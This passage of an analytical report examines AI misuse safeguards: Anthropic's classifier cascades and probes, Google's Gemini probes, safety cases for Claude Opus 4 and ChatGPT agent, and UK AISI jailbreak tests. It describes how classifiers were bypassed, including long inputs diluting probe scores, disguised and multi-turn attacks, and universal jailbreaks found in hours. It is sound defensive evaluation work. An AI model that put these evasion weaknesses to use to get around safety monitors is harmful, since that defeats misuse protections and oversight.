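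The redesign has three parts. Anthropic first replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request and then keeps checking the answer in the context of the request as the model writes it. This single classifier could do the work of the old input and output classifiers, but it used about 50% more compute than the two combined because a larger model now had to process the answers.

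Anthropic then split the work into a cascade. A small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which makes the decision. The small classifier can have a high false-alarm rate because a false alarm only triggers a second check, which users usually don't notice. In the first version, about 10% of traffic went to the larger classifier. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one, so screening everything still accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute.

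To reduce that cost, Anthropic replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. A language model produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p(harmful) = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the activations, W for the learned weights and b for a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives an example with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

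A probe that stopped an answer at any single suspicious token would cut off many innocent answers. The researchers therefore average its score over 16 tokens during training and use a similar running average in operation. They also adjust the training so that the probe can classify the beginning of an answer as harmless even if the answer turns harmful later.

A second layer helps most when it fails on different attacks from the first, and the probe does fairly well by this standard. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. But these were recorded attacks on older systems, and the red-teamers weren't trying to fool the probe and a classifier at once.

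In the final design, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier retrained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then averages the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

### Which baseline the savings use

Anthropic had red-teamers attack its older design and the three newer ones, with eight target questions each time. It counted a technique as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it drew out answers to more than five of the eight questions that scored at least half as high as the unrestricted model's. In the compute column below, the older design is set to 100.

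| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Classifier compute | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

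The paper's 40-fold reduction in compute compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Some of it comes from newer models and better engineering. In the first cascade, for example, the updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut compute to a third. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4.0's traffic. With either baseline, compute is no longer a serious reason to leave such classifiers out.

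Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, but this compares it with the 0.38-point increase of January 2025, which came from a small sample and a different set of classifiers. In the table, the older design refused 0.073% of requests, so the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs just before it. The 0.05% rate is still low, and some of the refused requests presumably deserved refusal. But it is an average over everyone who uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of whom never ask about pathogens or toxins, so it is a poor guide to how often biologists are refused, a problem that Claude Fable 5 later made much more visible.

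The apparent steady progress in the robustness column rests on very small counts. If the final system were no better than the older design, testers would still find one vulnerability or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and paid less for techniques that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people from working on partial jailbreaks. These tests are therefore weak evidence that the final system is the strongest of the four, though it may well be.

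The older design's results cast more doubt on the 2025 claims. Testers found four techniques that got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unrestricted model, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. This design resembled the prototype, but Anthropic had set its thresholds for ordinary use. The prototype's clean record was apparently due largely to its refusing almost half of all requests.

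### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has used probes against a different danger, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. This work, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), led to probes in the public versions of Gemini. They read only the user's input, at one layer of the model, while Anthropic's read both the input and the answer at all layers.

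Google's researchers found that long inputs could defeat a probe. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. A simple linear probe trained this way missed nearly every attack that came with a lot of other text, because it averaged its score over the whole input and the harmful part hardly affected the total. The researchers solved most of this by basing the score on the most suspicious short stretch of text instead.

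The next table shows how often three of their classifiers were wrong. The last row shows Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to look for misuse.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 14% | 99% | 63% | 48% | 11% |
| Google's selected probe | 9% | 3% | 26% | 42% | 7% |
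| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 14% |

The selected probe performs almost as well as the language model overall and uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Google also tried a cascade, which accepts the probe's decision when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest to the language model. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can make fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone with about one-fiftieth of the compute, though their error bars are wide.

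These error rates look much worse than Anthropic's results, but they come from a harder problem. Attackers' requests closely resemble those of people who defend networks, and both resemble ordinary programming. Google also set its thresholds by counting a false alarm on everyday traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The two companies measured different things, too. Google tested its classifiers on fixed sets of prompts and didn't measure how many hours an attacker would need.

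Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they cite work suggesting that stopping such attackers may be extremely hard or impossible. Their paper supports using low-compute probes as one layer among several, but not a safety case that relies on the probes to stop a determined person.

### What "none found" proves

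The headline result of *Constitutional Classifiers++* comes from 1,736 hours of testing, all on the final system. One tester found a high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours of work, and nobody found a technique that drew out answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The nearly 1.5 million attempts on the other three designs are counted separately.

Anthropic summarises this as finding no universal jailbreak. A footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The vulnerability the tester found worked on at least six of the eight, so it arguably qualifies. Anthropic's summary is correct only under a stricter definition that requires a jailbreak to work on all eight.

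Taking that standard as given, we can work out how much a clean record proves. Suppose that testers come across universal jailbreaks at random, at a steady average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in H hours is:

P(none in H hours) = e^(−λH)

If λ is high, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual convention is to reject any rate that would produce such luck less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 0.05 gives the highest rate that survives:

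λ = ln(20) / H ≈ 3 / H

The prototype's 3,000 hours of testing without a success give a 95% upper bound of one discovery per 1,000 hours. For the final system's 1,736 hours, the bound is about one per 580 hours. The prototype therefore has the stronger statistical record, although it was not usable.

At one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, one person working full-time would take about half a year to find one. The participants in the public challenge put in 3,700 hours in a week, so at the same rate they would find three or four. The real rate could be far lower than this bound, or even zero, but the test was too short to determine that.

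The calculation also counts every hour of testing equally, no matter who works it. In the prototype's test, 183 people shared 3,000 hours, or about 16 hours each. The only technique that got all eight questions answered against the exchange classifier took one person 100 hours to find. If a discovery needs 100 hours of one person's accumulated experience, 183 people working 16 hours each could easily miss what 30 people working 100 hours each would find, yet the formula gives both groups the same bound.

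Testers' skill matters at least as much. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts against the two-stage cascade and found no technique that got it to answer every question in full detail. Another footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools. A bound calculated from the bounty programme alone would have been badly wrong for these experts, although accurate for the programme's participants.

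Hours are a doubtful measure of attackers' effort because attacks can be automated. No universal jailbreak was found against the final system, which gives an upper bound of about one per 66,000 attempts. A script sending one prompt per second would make that many attempts in 18 hours if its account stayed open. A script's attempts may be less effective than a person's, but they need not be, and in February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers.

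A developer using the 3/H bound in a safety case therefore still needs Clymer and colleagues' premise that the testers are more capable than the attackers. Anthropic can defend that premise fairly well if the attackers are novices working alone, because it paid people with relevant experience and explained the task to them. It can't defend the premise if the attackers are a well-funded group, or novices who copy an expert's published technique.

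## How developers argued from classifiers to release, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with a similar set of defences. Neither company had shown that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but neither could rule it out, so each treated its model as dangerous. Both then had to argue that their safeguards were good enough, and they did so without estimating expected deaths.

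### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version then in force, committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. One set of these measures, ASL-3, becomes mandatory when a model can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests of this ability, and Anthropic reports that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. The company was still deciding whether Opus 4 met that threshold, and said it might return to weaker protections if it didn't.

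ASL-3 requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic argues that it can't quantify this requirement because there are no solid real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons. When it wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. The company sees its task as ending that situation, and claims to have done so. This claim is much easier to support than a limit on expected deaths, since red-teaming provides fairly direct evidence about it. But the claim doesn't establish how rare jailbreaks have to be, and the standard has no pass mark for red-teaming.

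A footnote in the safeguards report sets a strict baseline by defining harm relative to a world in which attackers have only the tools available in 2023. Under that definition, Anthropic could not excuse a dangerous release by pointing out that a rival already sold something similar.

The report lists seven ways an attacker might get lasting help from the model. Anthropic considers a publicly known universal jailbreak the most likely by far. An attacker might also find a jailbreak alone, buy one privately, abuse a trusted customer's exemption, steal the model's weights, use a stolen copy that someone else has spread, or learn enough from innocent-looking questions. Anthropic calls each of these six unlikely but estimates no probabilities. Some of its reasons are fairly good. For example, a private jailbreak would have to go unnoticed by bounty hunters for a long time, and every buyer would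 have to give up the reward for reporting it. Its reason for dismissing innocent-looking questions is much weaker, because Anthropic says only that it designed the classifiers to stop them.

### One day in five to ten

For the main threat, Anthropic expects a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It publishes no calculation for this estimate. Under it, a new jailbreak of this kind could appear every five to ten days if each were patched after one day, but only every 50 to 100 days if each lasted ten days, the upper end of Anthropic's estimate for ordinary fixes. The time each jailbreak lasts includes any time the company takes to notice it.

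How much this hinders an attacker depends on when the attacker needs the answers. In the invented project with 40 questions, a novice who can use only three answers a day, as in Clymer and colleagues' example, would need a working jailbreak on 14 days. If the attacker has one on one day in five, the project would take about 70 days, and if on one day in ten, about 140. But if the attacker can ask all 40 questions on the first day a jailbreak works and use the answers later, the delay may be only a week or so. The estimate is therefore reassuring only if attackers need repeated advice, which is plausible because people doing laboratory work run into unforeseen problems.

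### Anthropic's evidence

The four people who answered every question in the public challenge of February 2025 each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even after answering seven questions, each needed at least three hours of active work to answer the last one, so their techniques did not transfer without further effort. But the challenge tested older classifiers with questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic warns that the classifiers on Opus 4 might be less robust because they covered biology, were smaller, and had a lower target for false refusals. The 27-hour average in later tests of an older production design suggests that the warning was justified.

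Anthropic ran automated tests to connect the old results to the new classifiers. It collected jailbreak attempts from earlier bounty testing that had drawn out at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer. The system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1% of these attempts, and the version intended for release blocked 98.3%. Anthropic also used known jailbreak methods to disguise 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 examples, and the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. Like the automated tests of early 2025, these tests used only known attacks.

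Anthropic also argues that a jailbroken model is a worse assistant. In the public challenge, jailbroken answers scored on average about 70% as high as an unrestricted model's. But participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so many of them may have been able to get better answers than the ones they submitted.

A small trial gives better evidence. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unrestricted model, and eight had the safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The group with the unrestricted model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did not do significantly better than the internet group, although Anthropic had given it an extra day because of technical problems. With eight people in each group,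 the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic says readers should not assume that others would give the same result.

### Bounties, repairs and exemptions

Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. It calculates that the top prize would pay $520 an hour for 50 hours of skilled work. It also argues that few people have a reason to look for such jailbreaks, because the classifiers block only a narrow range of material and legitimate users can apply for an exemption. Narrow classifiers therefore have a security benefit as well as a commercial one, since blocking a lot of ordinary work would give many more people a reason to defeat them.

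To repair a classifier, Anthropic generates many variations on a reported jailbreak and retrains the classifier on them. In an experiment with about 16,000 recorded prompts, training on attacks from the first half of a red-teaming campaign cut the success rate of attacks from the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. False refusals on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Because both halves came from the same campaign, the experiment shows only that Anthropic can quickly block attacks similar to those it has already seen.

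Anthropic's promise about more serious failures is vaguer. If the company learns of a change that could materially weaken its argument, the official responsible for the policy will investigate and take "appropriate corrective action within 30 days". The report lists possible responses, which include stronger classifiers and higher bounties but not withdrawing the model, and describes them as examples rather than commitments.

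Anthropic exempts some customers from some of these blocks. It requires them to have an existing relationship with the company, and checks that each organisation is genuine, has basic security and has followed its rules in the past. Anthropic still monitors exempt customers and can restore the classifiers.

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can browse the web, run code and work with a user's files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, meaning it might give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had no definitive evidence of this but had turned on the safeguards anyway.

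OpenAI considered two routes to harm. The model could help novices make and use known biological threats, or help experts do so directly, a route its outside advisers had raised. Like Anthropic, OpenAI expected an attacker to need the model for weeks or months, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

Its defence begins with the model's own training. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates, the model gave a safe response 87.9% of the time. Two monitors then check all the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. The first is a fast classifier that decides whether the content concerns biology. If so, a slower reasoning model decides whether the user may see it.

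| Monitor | What it looks for | Recall (share caught) | Precision (share of flags that were right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Any biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, on hard cases | Dangerous biological help | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The system blocks content only if the first monitor passes it on and the second flags it as dangerous, so its overall recall is lower than that of either monitor. If the two recall figures applied independently to the same requests, the pair would catch about 80% of dangerous requests (0.96 × 0.838). The true figure may be somewhat higher, because OpenAI measured the topic classifier on ordinary traffic, and a request for help with a weapon may be easier to recognise as biology.

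The model's own training also reduces the number of unsafe answers that reach users, but by an uncertain amount. The model answered 12.1% of the red-teamers' prompts unsafely. If the monitors caught 80% of those answers, about 2.4% would reach the user. If they missed exactly the cases in which the model had failed, all 12.1% would. OpenAI used a different test set for each layer, so these figures are only a rough range. At 2.4%, a person free to keep trying would succeed about once in 40 attempts, which is why OpenAI's argument also depends on banning people who try.

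Anthropic's 99.7% and OpenAI's 83.8% come from different tests, so they don't show that Anthropic's classifiers are far better. Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 clearly harmful questions. OpenAI chose borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of its monitor.

### What ChatGPT agent's testers reported

Sixteen of OpenAI's experienced red-teamers, all with doctorates relevant to biosafety, attacked an early version of the product. They submitted 179 reports, of which 16 exceeded the company's threshold for biological risk. OpenAI says that in each case it either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content, but it doesn't say how many fell into each group.

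FAR.AI tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of defence but not all. It warned that the defence relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. It still judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

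The UK's AI Security Institute had much better access. According to OpenAI, it could study unreleased safeguards, use versions of the model with some protections removed, read the company's internal policy and the monitors' reasoning, and have certain defences switched off. Over four rounds of testing and patching, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI wrote in its system card that it had patched all seven and would share the updated system for further testing, so at launch the card had no result from the institute for the final system. The card also mentions early access for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but gives no separate findings from it.

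Seven universal attacks is a worrying total, even though real attackers would not have had the same help. The result is also a reason to give testers this kind of access, since FAR.AI found no complete bypass in its 40 hours.

To test whether its safeguarded AI agent helped novices, OpenAI gave them hour-long quizzes on two dangerous biological agents. Average scores were 44.7% without the AI agent and 50.5% with it on one quiz, and 37.8% without and 36.9% with it on the other. OpenAI then tested whether the benefit exceeded 0.6 standard deviations, its threshold for a large effect, and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Values this high count against a large effect, because reversing the test to look for evidence that the effect was below the threshold gives p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. This is useful evidence about an hour's help, but OpenAI's own threat model concerns people who use the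 AI agent for weeks or months.

OpenAI also ran two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. The process flagged every active red-teamer for high-priority review, and staff banned the accounts. This is one of the few direct tests of detection that either company published. But the red-teamers sent a large number of dangerous requests, and a patient attacker would presumably send fewer.

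On this basis, OpenAI claims that users "cannot cause severe harm" along the routes it studied. The evidence can support only the more modest claim that OpenAI makes later in the card, where it acknowledges that someone may find an unknown universal jailbreak after launch. OpenAI considers the remaining risk small enough because such jailbreaks are hard to find, users who try may lose their accounts, and the company expects to notice and fix any that become public.

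### What outsiders could check

Both companies' arguments depend on the same four claims as Clymer and colleagues' safety case. They published very different amounts of evidence for each.

| Claim | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards cover the right threats | Outline published, details internal; outside experts consulted | Outline published, details internal; outside experts consulted |
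| Evasion takes too much effort | Human tests of older classifiers; automated tests of the new ones | Recall figures; human tests of early versions |
| The developer notices failures | Methods described, no detection rate | One two-day test on red-teamers |
| Repairs come in time | One experiment on recorded attacks | Seven universal attacks patched, no times given |
| Someone outside reviewed the whole argument | No such review described | No such review described |

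In both cases, outsiders advised on the threats or attacked the safeguards, but the company decided whether the results justified release. OpenAI's card is a public summary of an internal safeguards report. The company's own advisory group used that report to conclude that the risk was sufficiently small. FAR.AI and the AI Security Institute could report that a defence was hard to break, but the card records no judgement from either on whether the defence was strong enough to justify release.

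Anthropic later let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates the dangers of advanced AI, review a complete argument about Opus 4. A pilot report that Anthropic (2025) finalised in October includes the review. The report covered the risk that the model itself might sabotage people's work, and the company did not need it to justify the release. Still, the review shows that an outsider can assess a whole risk argument and not only attack one part of it.

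Outside opinion of OpenAI's launch was mixed. In *Risky Business*, the biosecurity group NTI called the High classification a significant step. The AI Lab Watch blog's review, *ChatGPT Agent*, pointed out that the agent performed much like earlier models such as o3. This suggests that the classification was due as much to greater caution at OpenAI as to any jump in ability. The review also criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it met its own security standard for this level, and said such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

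OpenAI's card describes its security only in general terms, and OpenAI says the internal report contains details too useful to attackers to publish. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its redactions. The concern is legitimate, but it is a reason to show the details only to a trusted reviewer. Withholding them from everyone means the public has to take the company's word.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the time of the Opus 4 launch, stressed that all such commitments were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for frontier models. Anthropic was therefore able to change its own standard, and it did so nine months later.

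### Anthropic's new policy

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company no longer makes that promise unconditionally. It explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

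The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers "at least as robust as" its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with vetted exemptions, red-teaming and bounties. It recommends that every developer go further and make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument would have to show that people can't reliably get around the safeguards for long, which is very close to asking for a safety case. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee it.

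Keeping the classifiers as robust as before is a firmer promise, but it may protect less over time. Classifiers that were good enough for Opus 4 could be too weak for a model that gives much better advice, or against attackers who have had another year to practise. The policy also gives no method for comparing the robustness of two systems. In the February version, none of the four danger thresholds specifically concerns cyberattacks, although classifiers against them soon became central to Anthropic's releases.

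Anthropic may now also justify a release partly by pointing to the risks that other developers already impose. This weakens the strict 2023 baseline it used for Opus 4. If such a comparison plays a major part in a decision, the policy requires Anthropic to describe what it knows about its rivals' models and safeguards, and to get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic also promises to disclose when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk.

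Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a release apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It will delay such a model if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong safety argument, or if all the relevant competitors can make such arguments and its own protections fall short of theirs. Neither promise applies if competitors are close behind with weak safeguards, which is when competition is most dangerous. Anthropic argues that stopping alone would then do little good, which may be true.

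The policy does improve on 2025 by requiring a risk report every three to six months. Each report must connect a model's abilities, the threats and the safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic published the first in February 2026, with one appendix entirely redacted. Not every new model gets its own report, but if a model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must publish a discussion of what has changed.

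The company also says it will work towards having outsiders review these reports in full and publish their criticisms. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and will see almost everything the public version leaves out. But the review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. A model could therefore be dangerous enough to need classifiers against biological weapons without requiring this review. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

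Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. Updating it makes sense as the company learns more, but anyone assessing a release has to check which version applied.

### Choosing users as well as blocking requests

By mid-2026, Anthropic was offering its most capable model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners that protect critical software, through its Project Glasswing programme. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had the same weights but additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which succeeded them in September, describes the same arrangement.

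OpenAI had planned something similar for ChatGPT agent. Its system card describes a trusted-access programme through which vetted researchers in fields such as biodefence could get detailed answers to questions with both peaceful and harmful uses. The system would still refuse outright weapons requests. With GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group instead of relying on blocking alone.

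Trusted access is attractive because it uses information a classifier doesn't have. A defender and a criminal may ask for help with the same software flaw in nearly the same words, and no threshold can separate identical requests. Checking who is asking, where they work and how they protect their accounts may separate them fairly well. A developer can then set strict classifiers for everyone else with less disruption to legitimate work.

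The developer must then show that it vets people well, that they don't misuse their access, and that nobody steals their credentials. Anthropic treated this as one of its seven threats in 2025. It relied on vetting, continued monitoring and searches for leaked access keys, but published no figures for how well these worked. OpenAI likewise relied on strict conditions, and called the risk minimal before its programme had started. Vetting also tends to favour established organisations, so independent researchers and small companies may find it harder to qualify.

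Trusted access reduces the harm that classifiers do to approved users, but the public release still depends on how well the classifiers block. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, so someone who fully bypassed Fable 5's classifiers could get much of what Anthropic reserved for its partners.

Anthropic has also argued by comparison with its earlier releases. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the July predecessor of Opus 5.5, begins its risk assessment by stating that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on general release. With this comparison, the company doesn't have to argue every case from the beginning. For misuse, though, the comparison supports release only if the new model's safeguards are as strong as Fable 5's and the argument for releasing Fable 5 was sound.

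## UK AI Security Institute tests, from early chatbots to GPT-5.6

Most of the evidence behind the release decisions of 2025 came from the developers or from testers they had hired. The AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, is a government body that Britain set up in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. By the end of 2025 it had examined more than 30 frontier models. In its safeguard tests, staff pose as attackers and try to extract answers that break the developer's policy.

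AISI depends on developers' cooperation for much of this work. OpenAI calls its agreement with the institute voluntary, and AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI the same way. AISI has since made a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and one with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. Cooperation lets AISI see things that no customer can, such as the monitors' reasoning. But a developer that disliked the results could presumably offer less access next time.

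Developers also control much of what the public learns. AISI publishes general trends, often without naming the models that failed. Details about named OpenAI models, such as the seven universal attacks on early versions of ChatGPT agent, come mainly from the company's own system cards.

AISI published its first safeguard tests in May 2024. By the end of 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

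### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers about biological misuse. The first system took 10 minutes because an already public jailbreak worked. The second took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new technique. AISI describes this as a roughly 40-fold difference in effort.

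AISI credits the improvement to better safety training, real-time monitors such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks. But the comparison rests on one result per system, and the two results measure different kinds of work. Ten minutes is roughly long enough to look up and apply a known jailbreak. Once that jailbreak stops working, an attacker has to do original research, which takes much longer even if the new defences are only moderately good. Much of the 40-fold gain could therefore come from blocking known techniques. Blocking them is useful because most would-be attackers probably can't invent their own, but the comparison doesn't show that the second system was 40 times harder for an inventive expert to jailbreak.

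AISI also reports that the forbidden information it extracts with universal jailbreaks is almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide. When Anthropic argued for releasing Claude Opus 4, it had counted on jailbreaks reducing the quality of answers somewhat, but AISI's experience suggests that skilled attackers can avoid most of that loss. When AISI compared the two systems, however, it measured only how often the model complied, and it warns that this doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers.

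### Why protection varies so much

A good result in one domain is weak evidence about the others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, reports that jailbreaks took five hours of expert time for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

AISI gives two main reasons for such gaps. Developers often build extra monitors that cover only one category of request. Some categories also have fewer innocent uses than others, so developers can set a lower threshold for flagging requests in biology than in cybersecurity, where harmful requests look much like ordinary programming.

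Protection can be uneven even within one category. AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests directly, without a jailbreak. A safety case based only on how long jailbreaks take to find would miss this problem.

The strength of safeguards also varies between developers. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. AISI attributes this mostly to how much effort each company put into its defences and which products it chose to protect with the best ones.

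AISI and Gray Swan, a company that develops red-teaming tools, found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its robustness to attack. They compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, which means that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The competition tested AI agents against a selected set of attacks, so it does not directly measure how long a classifier would withstand an expert attacker. Still, the result fits Davies's view that the gains come from engineering work rather than greater intelligence. A developer can't assume that a new model will be as robust as the old one, because a more capable model can be easier to attack if the developer doesn't improve its monitors too.

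AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, but it argues that strong defences on the leading models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but attackers can't yet use it easily. The buffer shrinks when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because users can then remove its safeguards. In mid-2026, AISI found that two leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap is typical, even perfect classifiers on closed models would give defenders only about half a year.

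This goal is more modest than that of Clymer and colleagues' safety case, which requires expected harm to stay below a fixed limit. A developer relying on the buffer would need to show that defenders can do something useful with the time.

### What an expert hour measures

AISI measured how long a specialist took to find a working technique. A real attacker would probably need longer, because AISI's testers often know more about the defences than an outsider could. Clymer and colleagues also recommend adding time for account bans, which the trends report does not do. AISI expects a novice would take "far longer" than its expert did to develop something like the seven-hour attack.

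A safety case depends heavily on how much longer a novice would take than an expert to find a universal jailbreak. The following estimate uses the invented numbers from the earlier illustration of the uplift model and assumes that every novice has to find a jailbreak alone. Each novice has to search only once, because later requests need no further searching. To bring the uplift down to the limit of 50 deaths a year, the search would have to take each novice about 14 weeks of full-time work, or roughly 570 hours. A system that an expert can jailbreak in seven hours would therefore pass only if a novice needed about 80 times as long.

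That is quite possible, because many novices would never find a universal jailbreak. But AISI gives no figure for the ratio, and the ratio stops mattering once an expert publishes the technique. An expert-hour figure is much more useful for estimating how soon a jailbreak might appear than for estimating how many people could then use it.

The measure also depends on who the experts are. A team that attacks the same company's models release after release learns how the defences work. If the team needed seven hours each time, the defences might have been improving about as fast as the team.

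In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does part of the searching, a count of expert hours leaves out the cost of computing and may make repeating the search look more expensive than it is.

### GPT-5.5 and the unverified fix

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and treated it as "High" capability in cybersecurity. Its cyber classifiers worked in the same two stages as ChatGPT agent's biology monitors. OpenAI expanded what it blocked to include large-scale automated searches for software flaws and chaining several flaws into one attack. Vetted security professionals could still get help with these tasks through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

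According to OpenAI's system card, AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. It produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks. This meets even the strict definitions of "universal", although OpenAI doesn't say how many requests it supplied.

The Decoder, a technology news site, covered the result under the subheading "A universal jailbreak bypassed every safeguard". That goes somewhat further than what OpenAI reported. OpenAI also investigates and bans suspicious accounts, and it doesn't say whether this would have caught AISI's testers.

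OpenAI reported in its card that it then made several changes to the safeguards to fix the problem AISI had found. AISI could not check whether the final configuration worked, because the version OpenAI had given it was misconfigured.

OpenAI also had evidence from separate campaigns in which outside red-teamers attacked the cyber safeguards. It reports that the final launch configuration blocked every high-severity jailbreak it had verified from those campaigns. This is useful evidence about those jailbreaks, but it doesn't show whether the final configuration stopped AISI's technique, or whether AISI could have got through again with a small change to that technique.

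Clymer and colleagues' argument requires the developer to show that the safeguards tested are no stronger than those in use. Even a mundane configuration fault affects that assumption. With GPT-5.5, it prevented AISI from testing the version that mattered.

The biology results in the same card were better. Persistent experts could get the model itself to fail, but the reasoning classifier, added as a second layer, identified the high-priority jailbreaks. This again suggests that biology is the easier domain to defend.

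### GPT-5.6 and repeated rounds

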